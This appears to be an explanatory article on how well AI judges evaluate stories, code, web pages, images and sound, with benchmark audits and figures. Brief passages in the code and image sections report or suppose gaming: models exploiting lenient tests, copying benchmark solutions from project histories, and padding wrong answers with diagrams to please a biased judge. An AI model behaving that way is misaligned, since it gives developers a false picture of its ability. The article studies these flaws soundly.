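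This evidence shows that a gap exists for stories, but not that it is larger than in mathematics. Motwani and colleagues call their argument about novelty informal, and their own analysis shows why the size of the gap is hard to interpret. They prove that the expected gain from letting a judge choose between two outputs is a product:

gap = average difference in quality × judge's skill

Skill here is the judge's chance of picking the better output minus one half, with more weight on pairs that differ more. If two stories differ in quality by 0.2 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the judge picks the better one 70% of the time regardless of the difference, the gain is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. The gain would be the same if the stories differed by 0.4 and the judge were right only 60% of the time. A large gap in creative work could therefore come from uneven writing rather than good judging.

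The argument about novelty also leaves out some of the judge's work. To decide whether a story is new, a judge has to compare it with what other people have written. The judge should also compare it with the model's other stories, since a story that looks original on its own may be one of 50 near-copies.

The comparison with NP also fails here, because two good editors may disagree about a story, whereas any two programs that correctly check a route will return the same verdict. Motwani and colleagues acknowledge that a creative judge can only approximate quality, so choosing with it raises the expected quality but can't guarantee a good result. Davidson and colleagues treat aesthetic gaps as a separate category for a similar reason. They point out that people can recognise Shakespeare's brilliance without being able to reproduce it. But a modern reader of Shakespeare can draw on four centuries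 of other people's verdicts, which aren't available to the judge of a new story.

Pictures and sound add another difficulty, because the judge has to perceive the output correctly before it can assess it. A multimodal judge may miscount the wheels on a locomotive in an image, whereas a program that checks a route reads the list of towns exactly.

### Judging one answer and listing them all

Developers increasingly ask models to write the tests, answer keys and rubrics that other judges use. Writing these requires more than judging a given answer, because the model has to anticipate every acceptable answer.

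In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared how well models judge answers and how well they list them, using tasks with known answers. In one task, a model saw 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". It either judged the words one at a time or listed all those that fit. The researchers scored both with F1, which is 1 for a perfect result and falls when a model accepts wrong words or misses right ones. As the size of the Qwen2.5 models rose from 3 to 72 billion parameters, F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing. The gap between the judging and listing scores was about 0.29 for each of the two largest models.

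The models interpreted the rules correctly. When Chen and colleagues had three of the smaller models write each rule as a short program and ran the programs on the words, F1 was at least 0.98. The format caused part of the difficulty, since a checklist of all 15 words gave better results than a free list, but even with the checklist, scores for listing stayed well below those for judging.

The gap was also large for code. When the Qwen2.5 models judged whether programs were correct, their F1 scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.90. The tests they wrote rejected at least 94% of wrong programs but accepted only 19% to 42% of correct ones. Of 164 sets of tests written by the 14-billion-parameter model, 70% ran properly but rejected the benchmark's own solution, because the model had got an expected result wrong or invented a requirement.

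Chen and colleagues then repaired these tests by running a known correct program and replacing the wrong expected results with its output. The share of test sets that accepted the benchmark's solution rose from 21% to 69%, and these sets still caught about 95% of wrong programs. The model had chosen good inputs but had predicted the outputs poorly. This repair needs a correct program, which a developer may not have.

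Letting a model reason before it answers closes some of these gaps. The table gives F1 scores for two stronger models, with reasoning off and at a low setting.

| Task and model | Judging, without → with reasoning | Listing or writing tests, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Word lists, GPT-5.1 | 0.93 → 0.98 | 0.67 → 0.98 |
| Word lists, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.96 → 1.00 | 0.88 → 0.96 |
| Code tests, GPT-5.1 | 0.87 → 0.92 | 0.56 → 0.48 |
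| Code tests, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.65 → 0.86 |

With a simple rule, a model can use its reasoning to go through the words one by one. A description of what a program should do offers no such shortcut, and there reasoning helped Opus a great deal and GPT-5.1 not at all. (GPT-5.1's drop is within the margin of error.)

Missing answers are also hard to catch in review, because nothing on the list shows that they are missing. When the researchers planted errors in word lists, model reviewers flagged lists with a wrong addition 30 percentage points more often than correct lists. They flagged lists with an omission only 9 points more often than correct lists, a difference that could be due to chance.

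The same problem seems likely with rubrics for pictures and prose, which Chen and colleagues did not test. A rubric for the train party might award points for a locomotive, balloons and a clear date, but none for designing the invitation as a railway ticket, even if a judge would immediately prefer that design on seeing it.

### Can a judge keep up with better models?

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) studied this question by training models to write summaries, judge whether a summary had flaws, and describe a flaw. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the kingdom was actually in a video game.

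Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote summaries whose flaws were harder to find, but were also better at criticising their own work. People who saw a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. However, there was no clear trend of the critiques catching up with the models' yes-or-no verdicts on whether a summary was flawed. The larger models apparently still had relevant knowledge about flaws that they did not put into words, which leaves a human supervisor with a warning but nothing specific to check.

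In *Variation in Verification* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, then had each one check answers from all 15 without seeing the correct answer. Stronger models' mistakes were much harder to catch. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from the weak Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves or made other obvious mistakes, while strong ones tended to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it.

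A checker that catches few mistakes adds little. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and the checker accepts 98% of its correct answers. If the checker rejects 68% of the wrong answers, about 92% of the answers it accepts are correct. If it rejects only 17% of them, that figure falls to about 83%, compared with 80% without a checker.

On problems of medium difficulty, a model's accuracy as a checker rose steadily with its ability to solve problems, but on hard mathematics it levelled off at about 65%, where guessing scores 50%. Zhou and colleagues found that checkers often work out their own answer and compare it with the one they are checking. In 39% of the cases where a checker wrongly rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, it had made a mistake in its own solution. When a question has only one right answer, much of what looks like checking is therefore solving the problem, and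 the judge loses its advantage when the problem is too hard for it to solve.

The models in this experiment are now old, and current ones would catch many of the errors they missed. But current models also make fewer obvious errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro's high score on JudgeBench, for example, came from judging answers by the much older GPT-4o, so it is weak evidence of how well Gemini would judge answers from other current models.

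The gap between judging and making also does not consistently shrink or grow as models improve. It closes for a particular fact once the model has seen that fact often enough to state it, but new gaps open for more obscure facts. In the story experiment, the larger Qwen3 model gained more than the smaller one from choosing among its own outputs. For word lists, the gap between judging and listing stopped shrinking. So even if a judge outperforms today's generator, the same method may not work on the next one.

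Judging can be harder when a model is checking its own output, because it may miss the mistakes it tends to make. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) tested this by having models find errors in step-by-step reasoning about sound recordings. Only two of the models judged their own reasoning better than other models' reasoning. Some of the best judges overall were markedly worse at judging their own reasoning.

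A judge can still reliably evaluate a stronger generator if it has information that the generator lacks. Chandak and colleagues showed this with hard mathematics problems, using a measure of agreement that, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 when it judged answers unaided. When given the correct answer, it scored 0.98, and a Qwen3 model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97. The small model only had to recognise whether an answer meant the same as the correct one, without solving the problem itself. This works well when there is one correct answer, but a story has no correct version to compare with, and a working program may look nothing like the reference solution.

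## Code: passing tests, reading well and being accepted

A judge of code has an advantage that a judge of stories lacks, which is that a computer can run the output. But running a program only shows what it does on the inputs someone tries. It doesn't show what the program would do on other inputs, or whether the people who look after the software would want it. A verdict that code is "good" can therefore mean that it passes the given tests, that it does what the request asked in every case, or that a maintainer would accept it. (A maintainer is a programmer who decides which changes go into a project.)

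### One function, three verdicts

Suppose the website for the train party needs a guest list. The request is to take the names from the reply form and return them without repeats, in the order in which people replied. A model writes this Python function:

```python
def unique_guests(names):
    seen = []
    for name in names:
        if name not in seen:
            seen.append(name)
    return seen
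```

The request comes with two tests. An empty list should stay empty, and a list with Ana twice should come back with Ana once. The function passes both, but so would `list(set(names))`, a shorter version that can change the order of a longer list. Neither test uses a list with two different names, so the results don't show this difference. A programmer who reads the longer version can see that it keeps the order and works for any list of names.

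The maintainer might still reject it, perhaps because the project already has a function that every other page uses to remove repeats. If the maintainer later decides to treat "Ana" and "ana" as the same guest, someone will have to change both functions, and may forget one. No test of what the new function does today would reveal this problem. Maintainers also sometimes accept incorrect code because nobody has noticed the bug.

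### How tests err in both directions

Tests accept wrong code when they check too little, as with the scrambled guest list, and a model trained on such tests may learn to exploit the missing checks. Tests also reject correct code when they check for something the request never mentioned. For example, if the test calls `dedupe_guests`, a correct function named `unique_guests` fails.

Both errors affect the benchmarks that developers use to compare coding models. The best known, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. For each one, the model receives a user's report of the problem and the code from before a programmer fixed it. The model proposes a change, called a patch, and a grader runs hidden tests on it. Some of these tests failed before the programmer's fix and passed after it. Others passed both times, and check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

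OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having experts screen 1,699 problems for unfair tests, with three reviewers for each problem. By February 2026 it had stopped reporting scores on the set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why. Progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. It picked 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one.

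They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one task was to make a diagram tool read the type labels in Python code. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which wasn't mentioned in the task description, so they crashed on a correct solution that had no function of that name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the problem description left out. In one case, the original human patch had fixed three issues in a mathematics library. The benchmark described only one of them but tested for all three.

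The 138 problems were ones that models often failed, so 59.4% overstates the fault rate for the whole benchmark. Still, the 82 faulty problems make up 16% of the 500 and could account for most of the 19 points the best model was missing.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers in training. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a problem's description and the human fix when given only the problem's ID. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning mentioned a setting that the project introduced in a later version. The tests required that setting, but the request didn't mention it. Unfair tests and leaked answers therefore make each other worse, because a model that remembers an unstated name from training has an advantage on tests that require it.

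OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer set with 731 public tasks. After auditing the set, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimating that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The engineers found overly strict tests and vague requests, but also tests that let incomplete solutions pass, which they named as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. A separate audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable as written.

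The best models had already reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, these models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. They either guessed what the tests required, remembered it, or passed because the tests were lenient. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

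### What maintainers reject

Better tests still would not show whether a maintainer would want the code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares test results with maintainers' judgements. (METR is an organisation that measures what AI models can do. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging it into main makes it part of the official code.) Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They did not know whether a model or a person had written each patch.

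The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model whose patches were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below the test pass rate. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

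The 68% works like an agreement ceiling, since it measures how often a second review confirms a project's own earlier decision. It's a rough estimate based on 47 patches. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points, so there is a gap across the whole range. Fussiness over details doesn't fully explain it. When METR counted every patch that the maintainers rated at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, the models' scores were still about half their test scores.

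Some of the rejected patches were untidy or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were not meant to check. Others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the reported problem, and the tests had not caught these errors. GPT-5 had more patches rejected for poor code quality than the Claude models did, a difference that test scores alone would not have shown.

The comparison with people is unfair to the models in one way, because programmers usually revise a patch after a maintainer comments on it, while each model had a single attempt. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. On the other hand, the maintainers ignored the models' failure to write tests, which would normally count against a patch.

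### How FrontierCode grades acceptability

Asking maintainers to review every patch is slow, so a benchmark needs to record their standards in advance. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tried to do this. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote tasks based on their own code, spending more than 40 hours on each, and listed what a patch would need for them to merge it.

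Each criterion is either a blocker, meaning a maintainer wouldn't merge a patch that fails it, or a lesser mark of quality. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. In the guest list example, keeping the names in order would be a blocker and reusing the project's existing function might be one, while a clear variable name would only earn extra points.

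Programs check as many of the criteria as possible. Besides running hidden tests, they can limit which files a patch changes and how many lines it adds. They also run the model's own tests on the old, faulty code, because a test that passes there hasn't detected the fault. For open-ended tasks, an LLM first adapts the hidden tests to the names the model chose, so that a patch doesn't fail just because it uses the name `unique_guests` where the tests use `dedupe_guests`. An LLM judge assesses only the qualities that a program can't easily check, such as readability and design.

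One of the published tasks resembles the guest-list example. The task is to make a C++ program print all its warnings through a single function. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly. The user sees the same text either way. But if someone later changes the function to write to a file, for example, only the first line of each of these warnings will end up there. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch scores zero.

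To find errors in FrontierCode's grading, each task's author writes a deliberately bad solution and tries to get it past the criteria, then writes a valid but unusual one to see whether the criteria reject it. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode wrongly accepts solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has stricter criteria and larger tasks than version 1.1. Its reference solutions change 67% more files, and its tasks now include security fixes and speed improvements.

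| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |

In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. A patch that clears every blocker can still lose points for quality, so the score is not the share of patches that a maintainer would merge. The share that clears every blocker must be at least as high as the score.

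The new version separates the models much more clearly. The six in the table were within 8 points of each other on version 1.1 but span 22 points on 2.0, and SWE-2 fell from third to last. Because the tasks and the criteria changed together, it's impossible to tell from the scores which change made the difference.

How closely the grades match real decisions is also uncertain. Cognition sells a coding agent, and the research group Epoch AI labels the *FrontierCode 1.1* entry in its list of benchmarks "Not enough info". Repeating METR's study with patches that FrontierCode has already graded would be a good check.

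### Judging code by reading it

Many code changes have no tests, and writing good tests takes time, so developers also ask LLM judges to assess code without running it. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found 42 studies of LLM judges in software engineering, 27 of which covered generated code.

Language models that judge code can be too strict, even though faulty code often looks fine. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (March 2026), Jin and Chen took more than 700 short programming exercises, each with a correct solution and a faulty one, and asked five models whether the code met the written requirement. On HumanEval, one of the three sets of exercises, GPT-4o accepted only 2% of the faulty programs but rejected 26% of the correct ones. On MBPP, another of the sets, GPT-4o rejected 36% of the correct programs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 58.5%.

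Asking for more detail often made this worse. When GPT-4o also had to explain any rejection and supply a fix, it rejected 73% of the correct HumanEval programs and accepted none of the faulty ones. Its overall accuracy fell from 86% to 63%. Claude's rejection rate on the same exercises rose less, from 26% to 36%.

This doesn't mean that reasoning harms a judge, since the models had to give their verdict before explaining it. The prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix only if the answer was no, which may have suggested that there was something to fix. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on judging and listing, models judged programs somewhat better when they could reason before answering.

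In nearly half of the wrongful rejections, the model's stated reason was a flaw in the program's logic, often without an input that would expose it. In another 14%, the reason was a requirement that wasn't in the exercise description. Jin and Chen propose testing both the original program and the model's "fix" to see whether the fix corrects anything. But some of the rejections may have been fair. The programs counted as correct were the exercises' reference solutions, and a short description can leave room for a case that the reference solution handles badly.

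Irrelevant wording in the prompt can also change a verdict. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) had LLM judges choose between a good and a bad piece of code, then repeated the comparison with the same code and one cue added to the prompt. A cue might attribute one version to an authority, describe it as the refined version, or add a distraction. When a GPT-based judge compared sets of tests, a distraction lowered its accuracy from 77.5% to 62.5%. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the judge lost more than half of its advantage over chance.

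Some cues raised accuracy because they happened to favour the right answer. A judge can therefore score well on a benchmark whose prompts contain such cues and do badly elsewhere. This is a practical problem when a coding agent submits its patch with a confident summary of how thoroughly it has improved the code. Zhao and colleagues recommend that researchers report both a judge's accuracy and how far such cues move its verdicts.

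Even a judge that has passed a careful test may miss basic errors in new outputs. Shen (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?*, studied merge conflicts, where two programmers change the same lines of a file and someone has to combine their versions. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared each proposed resolution with the one the developers had used. It was tested on 292 resolutions by older merging tools, which people had already labelled. Every resolution it accepted was acceptable (100% precision), though it found only 64.6% of the acceptable ones, so it seemed strict but trustworthy.

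Shen then used the judge to grade 132 resolutions by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. A simple program found that five were structurally broken. Three were not valid Java, and two declared the same thing twice. The judge accepted four of the five.

The perfect precision came from different outputs, which may have had other kinds of faults. The judge also saw only the disputed lines and the two resolutions, while the program checked the whole file with the new resolution in place, where a duplicate is easier to find. And the judge had to decide whether the two resolutions meant the same thing, which a stray bracket hardly affects. Whatever the reason, a parser (a program that checks whether code follows the rules of its language) catches an invalid file using almost no compute.

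### Web pages: reading the code or using the page

A web page is harder to judge by reading, because much of what matters happens when someone uses it. In *WebDevJudge*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested judges on pairs of web pages that two models had built for the same request, such as a page for book reviews. They started with 10,501 pairs from a public site where users vote for the better page. They removed unclear requests and pages that didn't work, then labelled a sample, which left 654 pairs, including 109 ties.

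The users' votes were poor reference labels. When two experts relabelled 100 pairs, they agreed with each other 65% of the time and with the original votes only 53% of the time. The researchers therefore gave the annotators a rubric tree for each request, made up of small yes-or-no checks on what the user wanted, what the page shows and how it behaves. Agreement rose to 92% in a trial on 50 pairs and was about 90% in a sample of the final labels. But the trees, most of which were written by a model, also influenced what the annotators looked for. A judge with different but reasonable priorities would score lower against these labels.

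GPT-4.1 was the best AI judge, matching 70.3% of the labels in pairwise comparison, while people matched 84.6%. It did almost as well with the code alone, at 69.6%, but scored 60.6% with only a screenshot of the page as it first loads, which doesn't show what the buttons do. When it graded each page separately instead of comparing pairs, its score fell from 70.3% to 60.9%.

Li and colleagues trace many of the errors to two weaknesses. One is that the judges often failed to recognise functional equivalence, meaning that two different designs do the same job. For example, one request called for a row of stars to rate a "Demonstration", but the page labelled the row "Presentation". The instructions said to accept equivalent features even if the exact text differed. A person accepted the row, but an LLM judge and an agent that used the page both marked it as missing.

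The other weakness was judging feasibility, meaning whether a user can complete a task on the page. The researchers wrote 502 test cases, each with a page, a task and the expected result. Two LLM judges read the code, while UI-TARS-1.5, an agent that clicks and types like a user, tried the tasks. In the table, precision is the share of tasks judged feasible that were feasible, and recall is the share of feasible tasks that were judged feasible.

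| Judge | Method | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | reads the code | 72.1% | 90.0% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | reads the code | 69.6% | 93.5% | 73.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | uses the page | 82.4% | 70.3% | 75.1% |

GPT-4.1 and the agent were equally accurate but made opposite mistakes. GPT-4.1 judged a page by reading it, so it could accept a broken button because there was code behind it. On the party website, it might approve a reply form that never sends the reply. The agent could catch that fault by using the form, but it could also get stuck on a page that works and mark the page as broken. It might reject a good form because it couldn't operate the date picker.

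Combining the two methods raised GPT-4.1's agreement with the labels only slightly, from 65.0% to 66.2%. For the checks that involve using the page, Li and colleagues counted a feature as present if either the reader or the agent approved it. This rule recovers features that the agent failed to operate, but it keeps every mistake in which the reader approved a broken button. A better rule might let the agent also answer "could not complete the task" and use the reader's verdict only in those cases.

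These models are from 2025, and agents have since become much better at using software, so the agent's recall has probably improved the most. Better navigation is less likely to fix the labelling problem, because it depends on what the user would accept.

### What running the code can settle

Running code gives a firm answer to a question once someone has turned that question into a check. A compiler or parser determines whether the code is valid, existing tests show whether a change breaks anything they cover, and a timer shows whether the changed code is faster on a given task.

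Without such checks, even experts may not have enough information to judge code. In *AutoRefine*, Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) studied patches at Meta that an AI agent had written for tasks with hidden tests. Two teams of engineers read 36 patches that had failed, spending about five minutes on each without running anything. One team failed to identify 33 as incorrect, and the other missed 32. In a related check on 13 failures, a model that had been given the outcomes could explain only one failure from the patch, because the other patches read as correct code.

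Seeing a correct solution helps an LLM judge assess code. When a judge could compare each patch with the one programmers had used, its chance-corrected agreement with the hidden tests was 0.36. Rewriting its instructions based on past mistakes raised this to 0.60, though it still missed about a third of the patches that failed the tests.

Running code doesn't determine which checks to write. Someone has to judge whether "Presentation" is acceptable in place of "Demonstration", whether the order of the guests matters, and whether a second copy of a function will cause trouble later. A computer-checked proof can cover every possible input to a small program, but only after someone has stated precisely what the program should do.

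A maintainer's decision can also depend on facts outside the code. Shahidi and colleagues looked at changes that another Meta agent wrote and the company abandoned after review, and found 57 where the reviewers' comments gave a reason. In 27 cases, the reason was a problem visible in the change. The other 30 were duplicates, had been overtaken by other work, or had sat untouched until an automatic clean-up closed them. A judge that sees only the code can't predict those 30 decisions.

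## Images: faithfulness, realism and the limits of machine vision

Unlike code, an image can't be run to check whether it works, so a judge has to rely on what it can see. It may look for three things. Faithfulness is how well the image matches the request. Realism is how convincingly it resembles the kind of image it imitates, such as a photograph or a printed card. Technical quality is freedom from flaws such as blur, misspelt lettering or a hand with six fingers.

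An image can be realistic without being faithful to the request, or the reverse. A sharp, convincing photograph of a steam engine is useless as a party invitation if it leaves out the date. An invitation with the right date and address may show a locomotive whose wheels float above the track. Whether a detail is a flaw can also depend on the request, since a surrealist might want a hand with six fingers.

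### Four automatic measures

The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017, measures realism by comparing a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. An image classifier turns each picture into 2,048 numbers that describe its content. FID then compares the two sets:

FID = |μ_real − μ_gen|² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_real Σ_gen)^½)

Here μ is the average of the numbers in a set, Σ is a table of how they vary together, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a table. If each picture had only one number, the formula would reduce to the squared difference in averages plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the real pictures had an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the generated ones had 6 and 1, FID would be 1 + 1 = 2, where lower is better.

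The FID calculation doesn't use the requests. If a generator sent every parent a card meant for someone else, the set of pictures would be the same and so would the FID. FID also can't show which of two cards is better, because it measures only whole sets.

CLIPScore, from 2021, measures faithfulness. It uses CLIP, a model that learned from captioned pictures to place each picture near its own caption. CLIP turns the picture and the request into two lists of numbers, and the score depends on the angle between them:

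CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(picture, request), 0)

CLIP represents the whole request as one list of numbers, so details can get lost. "A red engine pulling a blue carriage" and "a blue engine pulling a red carriage" use the same words, and CLIP may barely distinguish them.

VQAScore, from 2024, instead prompts a vision model to answer whether the picture shows what the request describes. The score is the probability that the model answers "yes". A model that processes the request as a sentence is more likely to identify which vehicle should be red.

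ImageReward (2023), the preference-trained reward model mentioned earlier, builds on a model that matches images with captions. Its score combines faithfulness, realism and technical quality in whatever proportions the human raters applied.

These measures do poorly on pictures from newer generators. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on pairs of pictures from systems such as GPT-Image-1 and Imagen 4. (FID can't be tested this way.) The test works like RewardBench, so guessing would score 50%. CLIPScore scored 51.0%, ImageReward 54.0% and VQAScore 58.3%.

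Hu and colleagues suggest one reason may be that the older reward models learned from images made by earlier generators. *RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results that support this. On GenAI-Bench, an older set of image pairs, the 2023 reward model PickScore matched people's choices 70.0% of the time, compared with 65.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the newer pairs, PickScore fell to 57.6% while Claude rose to 70.8%. If the newer pairs were simply harder, both scores should have fallen.

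### Multimodal RewardBench 2

The benchmark has four tasks with 1,000 pairs each, drawn from 23 models and agents:

- **Text-to-image:** draw a picture from a written request.
- **Image editing:** change or combine one to three given pictures.
- **Interleaved generation:** produce text and pictures together, such as an illustrated story.
- **Multimodal reasoning:** solve a visual problem, sometimes by drawing along the way.

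For the first three tasks, Hu and colleagues began by removing easy pairs. Nine judge models compared each pair in both orders, giving 18 verdicts, and the researchers dropped the pair if at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. Three professional annotators then rated each remaining pair on a seven-point scale, without knowing which model had made which output. The researchers dropped pairs whose ratings were far apart, averaged near the middle or produced a tie. They kept about half of the 5,900 annotated pairs.

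The reasoning problems have correct answers, so three annotators checked each solution separately. Each preferred solution had the right answer and reasoning that all three accepted. Each rejected solution had either a wrong answer or reasoning in which all three found major errors.

| Judge | Text-to-image | Image editing | Interleaved | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 74.9% | 76.4% | 79.5% |
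| GPT-5 | 70.5% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | 71.3% | 75.1% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1% | 67.3% | 70.5% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 65.0% | 61.5% | 51.9% |

The annotators agreed with each other on 95.6% of the pairs in the first three tasks. The formula for the agreement ceiling implies that a perfect judge would match their majority vote more than 99% of the time. The true ceiling is probably a little lower, because the researchers selected pairs for agreement and some borderline pairs will have passed by chance. Still, disagreement among people explains very little of Gemini 3 Pro's 25-point shortfall.

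That gap doesn't measure how often judges err on ordinary images. The first filter removed pairs that were easy for models, which lowers the judges' scores. Suppose 40% of ordinary pairs are easy, and a judge gets 98% of those and 75% of the rest right. It would score 84% overall but only 75% on the benchmark. The second filter removed pairs on which people disagreed, which raises the human figure. Restoring those pairs would lower human agreement and probably the judges' scores too, so a judge could be more or less accurate on ordinary images than on the benchmark.

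In 57% of the pairs, both outputs came from the same model, and in the three generation tasks judges agreed with people less often on these pairs. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 79.7% of text-to-image pairs from different generators but 70.4% of pairs from the same one. On interleaved outputs, GPT-5's agreement fell from 82.1% to 69.4%. As with the pairs in JudgeBench, a shared style leaves the judge fewer differences to judge by.

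The lower figure applies to a parent who asks one generator for eight cards and lets a judge pick the best. A judge can still help in this case. When GPT-5 picked from eight pictures by the generator FLUX, the score on a separate benchmark rose from 73% to 79%.

On the reasoning task, the models showed a different fault, a bias toward solutions with pictures. When one solution in a pair included pictures and the other was only text, GPT-5 chose correctly 88.2% of the time if the better solution had pictures, but only 38.9% if it was plain text, which is worse than guessing. The gap was 27.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 17.9 for Gemini 3 Pro. Such a bias would be harmful in training, because a model could raise its score by adding a diagram to a wrong answer.

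### The same judge on text, images, video and sound

Comparing results across media is hard when each study uses different judges. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) had the same models judge 3,725 pairs of outputs from nine tasks. Each pair came with a written criterion, and three annotators marked which output met it better or called a tie. The table shows how two of the models scored on the generation tasks. Guessing scores 50% without ties and about 33% with them.

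| Outputs compared | GPT-4o, without ties | GPT-4o, with ties | Gemini 2.0 Flash, without ties | Gemini 2.0 Flash, with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers | 86.9% | 78.2% | 85.3% | 74.1% |
| Pictures | 69.6% | 59.3% | 70.5% | 62.3% |
| Edited pictures | 73.9% | 69.9% | 72.0% | 65.5% |
| Videos | 73.2% | 65.0% | 74.3% | 67.5% |
| 3D objects | 77.7% | 70.9% | 79.2% | 68.5% |
| Sounds | 53.3% | 44.5% | 60.9% | 31.9% |

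Both judges scored about 15 points or more lower on images than on text, and close to chance on sound. (The sound score in the GPT-4o column comes from a separate audio version of the model.) These models are now old, so the differences between media are more informative than the scores.

The pairs were not equally difficult, which explains some unknown part of those differences. For example, all the sounds came from one generator, while the pictures came from 27. But the 3D objects also came from one generator, and the judges did well on them, so the use of one generator can't fully explain the results for sound. The judges saw each 3D object as pictures from several angles, a much more familiar kind of input for these models.

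The judges were also better at assessing text about sounds than the sounds. When the two outputs were written answers to a question about a clip, GPT-4o's audio version scored 71.0% without ties. It could apparently interpret single clips well enough to assess a description, but it could not reliably pick the better of two clips.

Jin and colleagues call their test set Omni-RewardBench, but a separate benchmark has the same name. In *Omni-RewardBench*, Chan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on their own data and also found that current models fall short as judges. Common faults included perception errors, overreliance on one medium and failure to combine information from several.

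### Comparing pictures and writing criteria

Asking the judge to compare two pictures, instead of scoring each one separately, often helps a great deal. In *GenArena*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that switching to comparison raised the small open model Qwen3-VL 8B's agreement with people from 49.1% to 60.5% on generated pictures and from 58.3% to 83.7% on one set of edited pictures. Comparison also helped with web pages. But a reward model that had already learned to score pictures did slightly worse with comparison, falling from 75.0% to 73.3% on the same edited pictures.

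Comparison also made the verdicts more stable. The researchers ran the judge five times on each of four sets and measured how well the runs agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 0.52 to 0.73 for separate scores and from 0.66 to 0.86 for comparisons.

A judge's accuracy also depends on whether it may declare a tie. On pairs with a clear human preference, the model was right 54.9% of the time when it could call a tie and 83.9% when it had to choose. It had called a tie on about 39% of these pairs, and guessing on them would have raised its score only to about 74%. If its other verdicts stayed the same, it must have been right on about 75% of the pairs it had called ties. So the model could often detect a difference between two pictures that it had declared equal.

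*GenArena* also ranks image-editing models by these comparisons. On one set of prompts, its ranking correlated at 0.86 with a public leaderboard based on users' votes, compared with 0.36 for a ranking based on separate scores. This is weaker evidence than the accuracy figures because there were only seven models and the two rankings used different judges. On a larger set of prompts, the correlation with the leaderboard was 0.87 for basic edits but 0.50 for edits that combined several pictures. Li and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the leaderboard's simpler requests.

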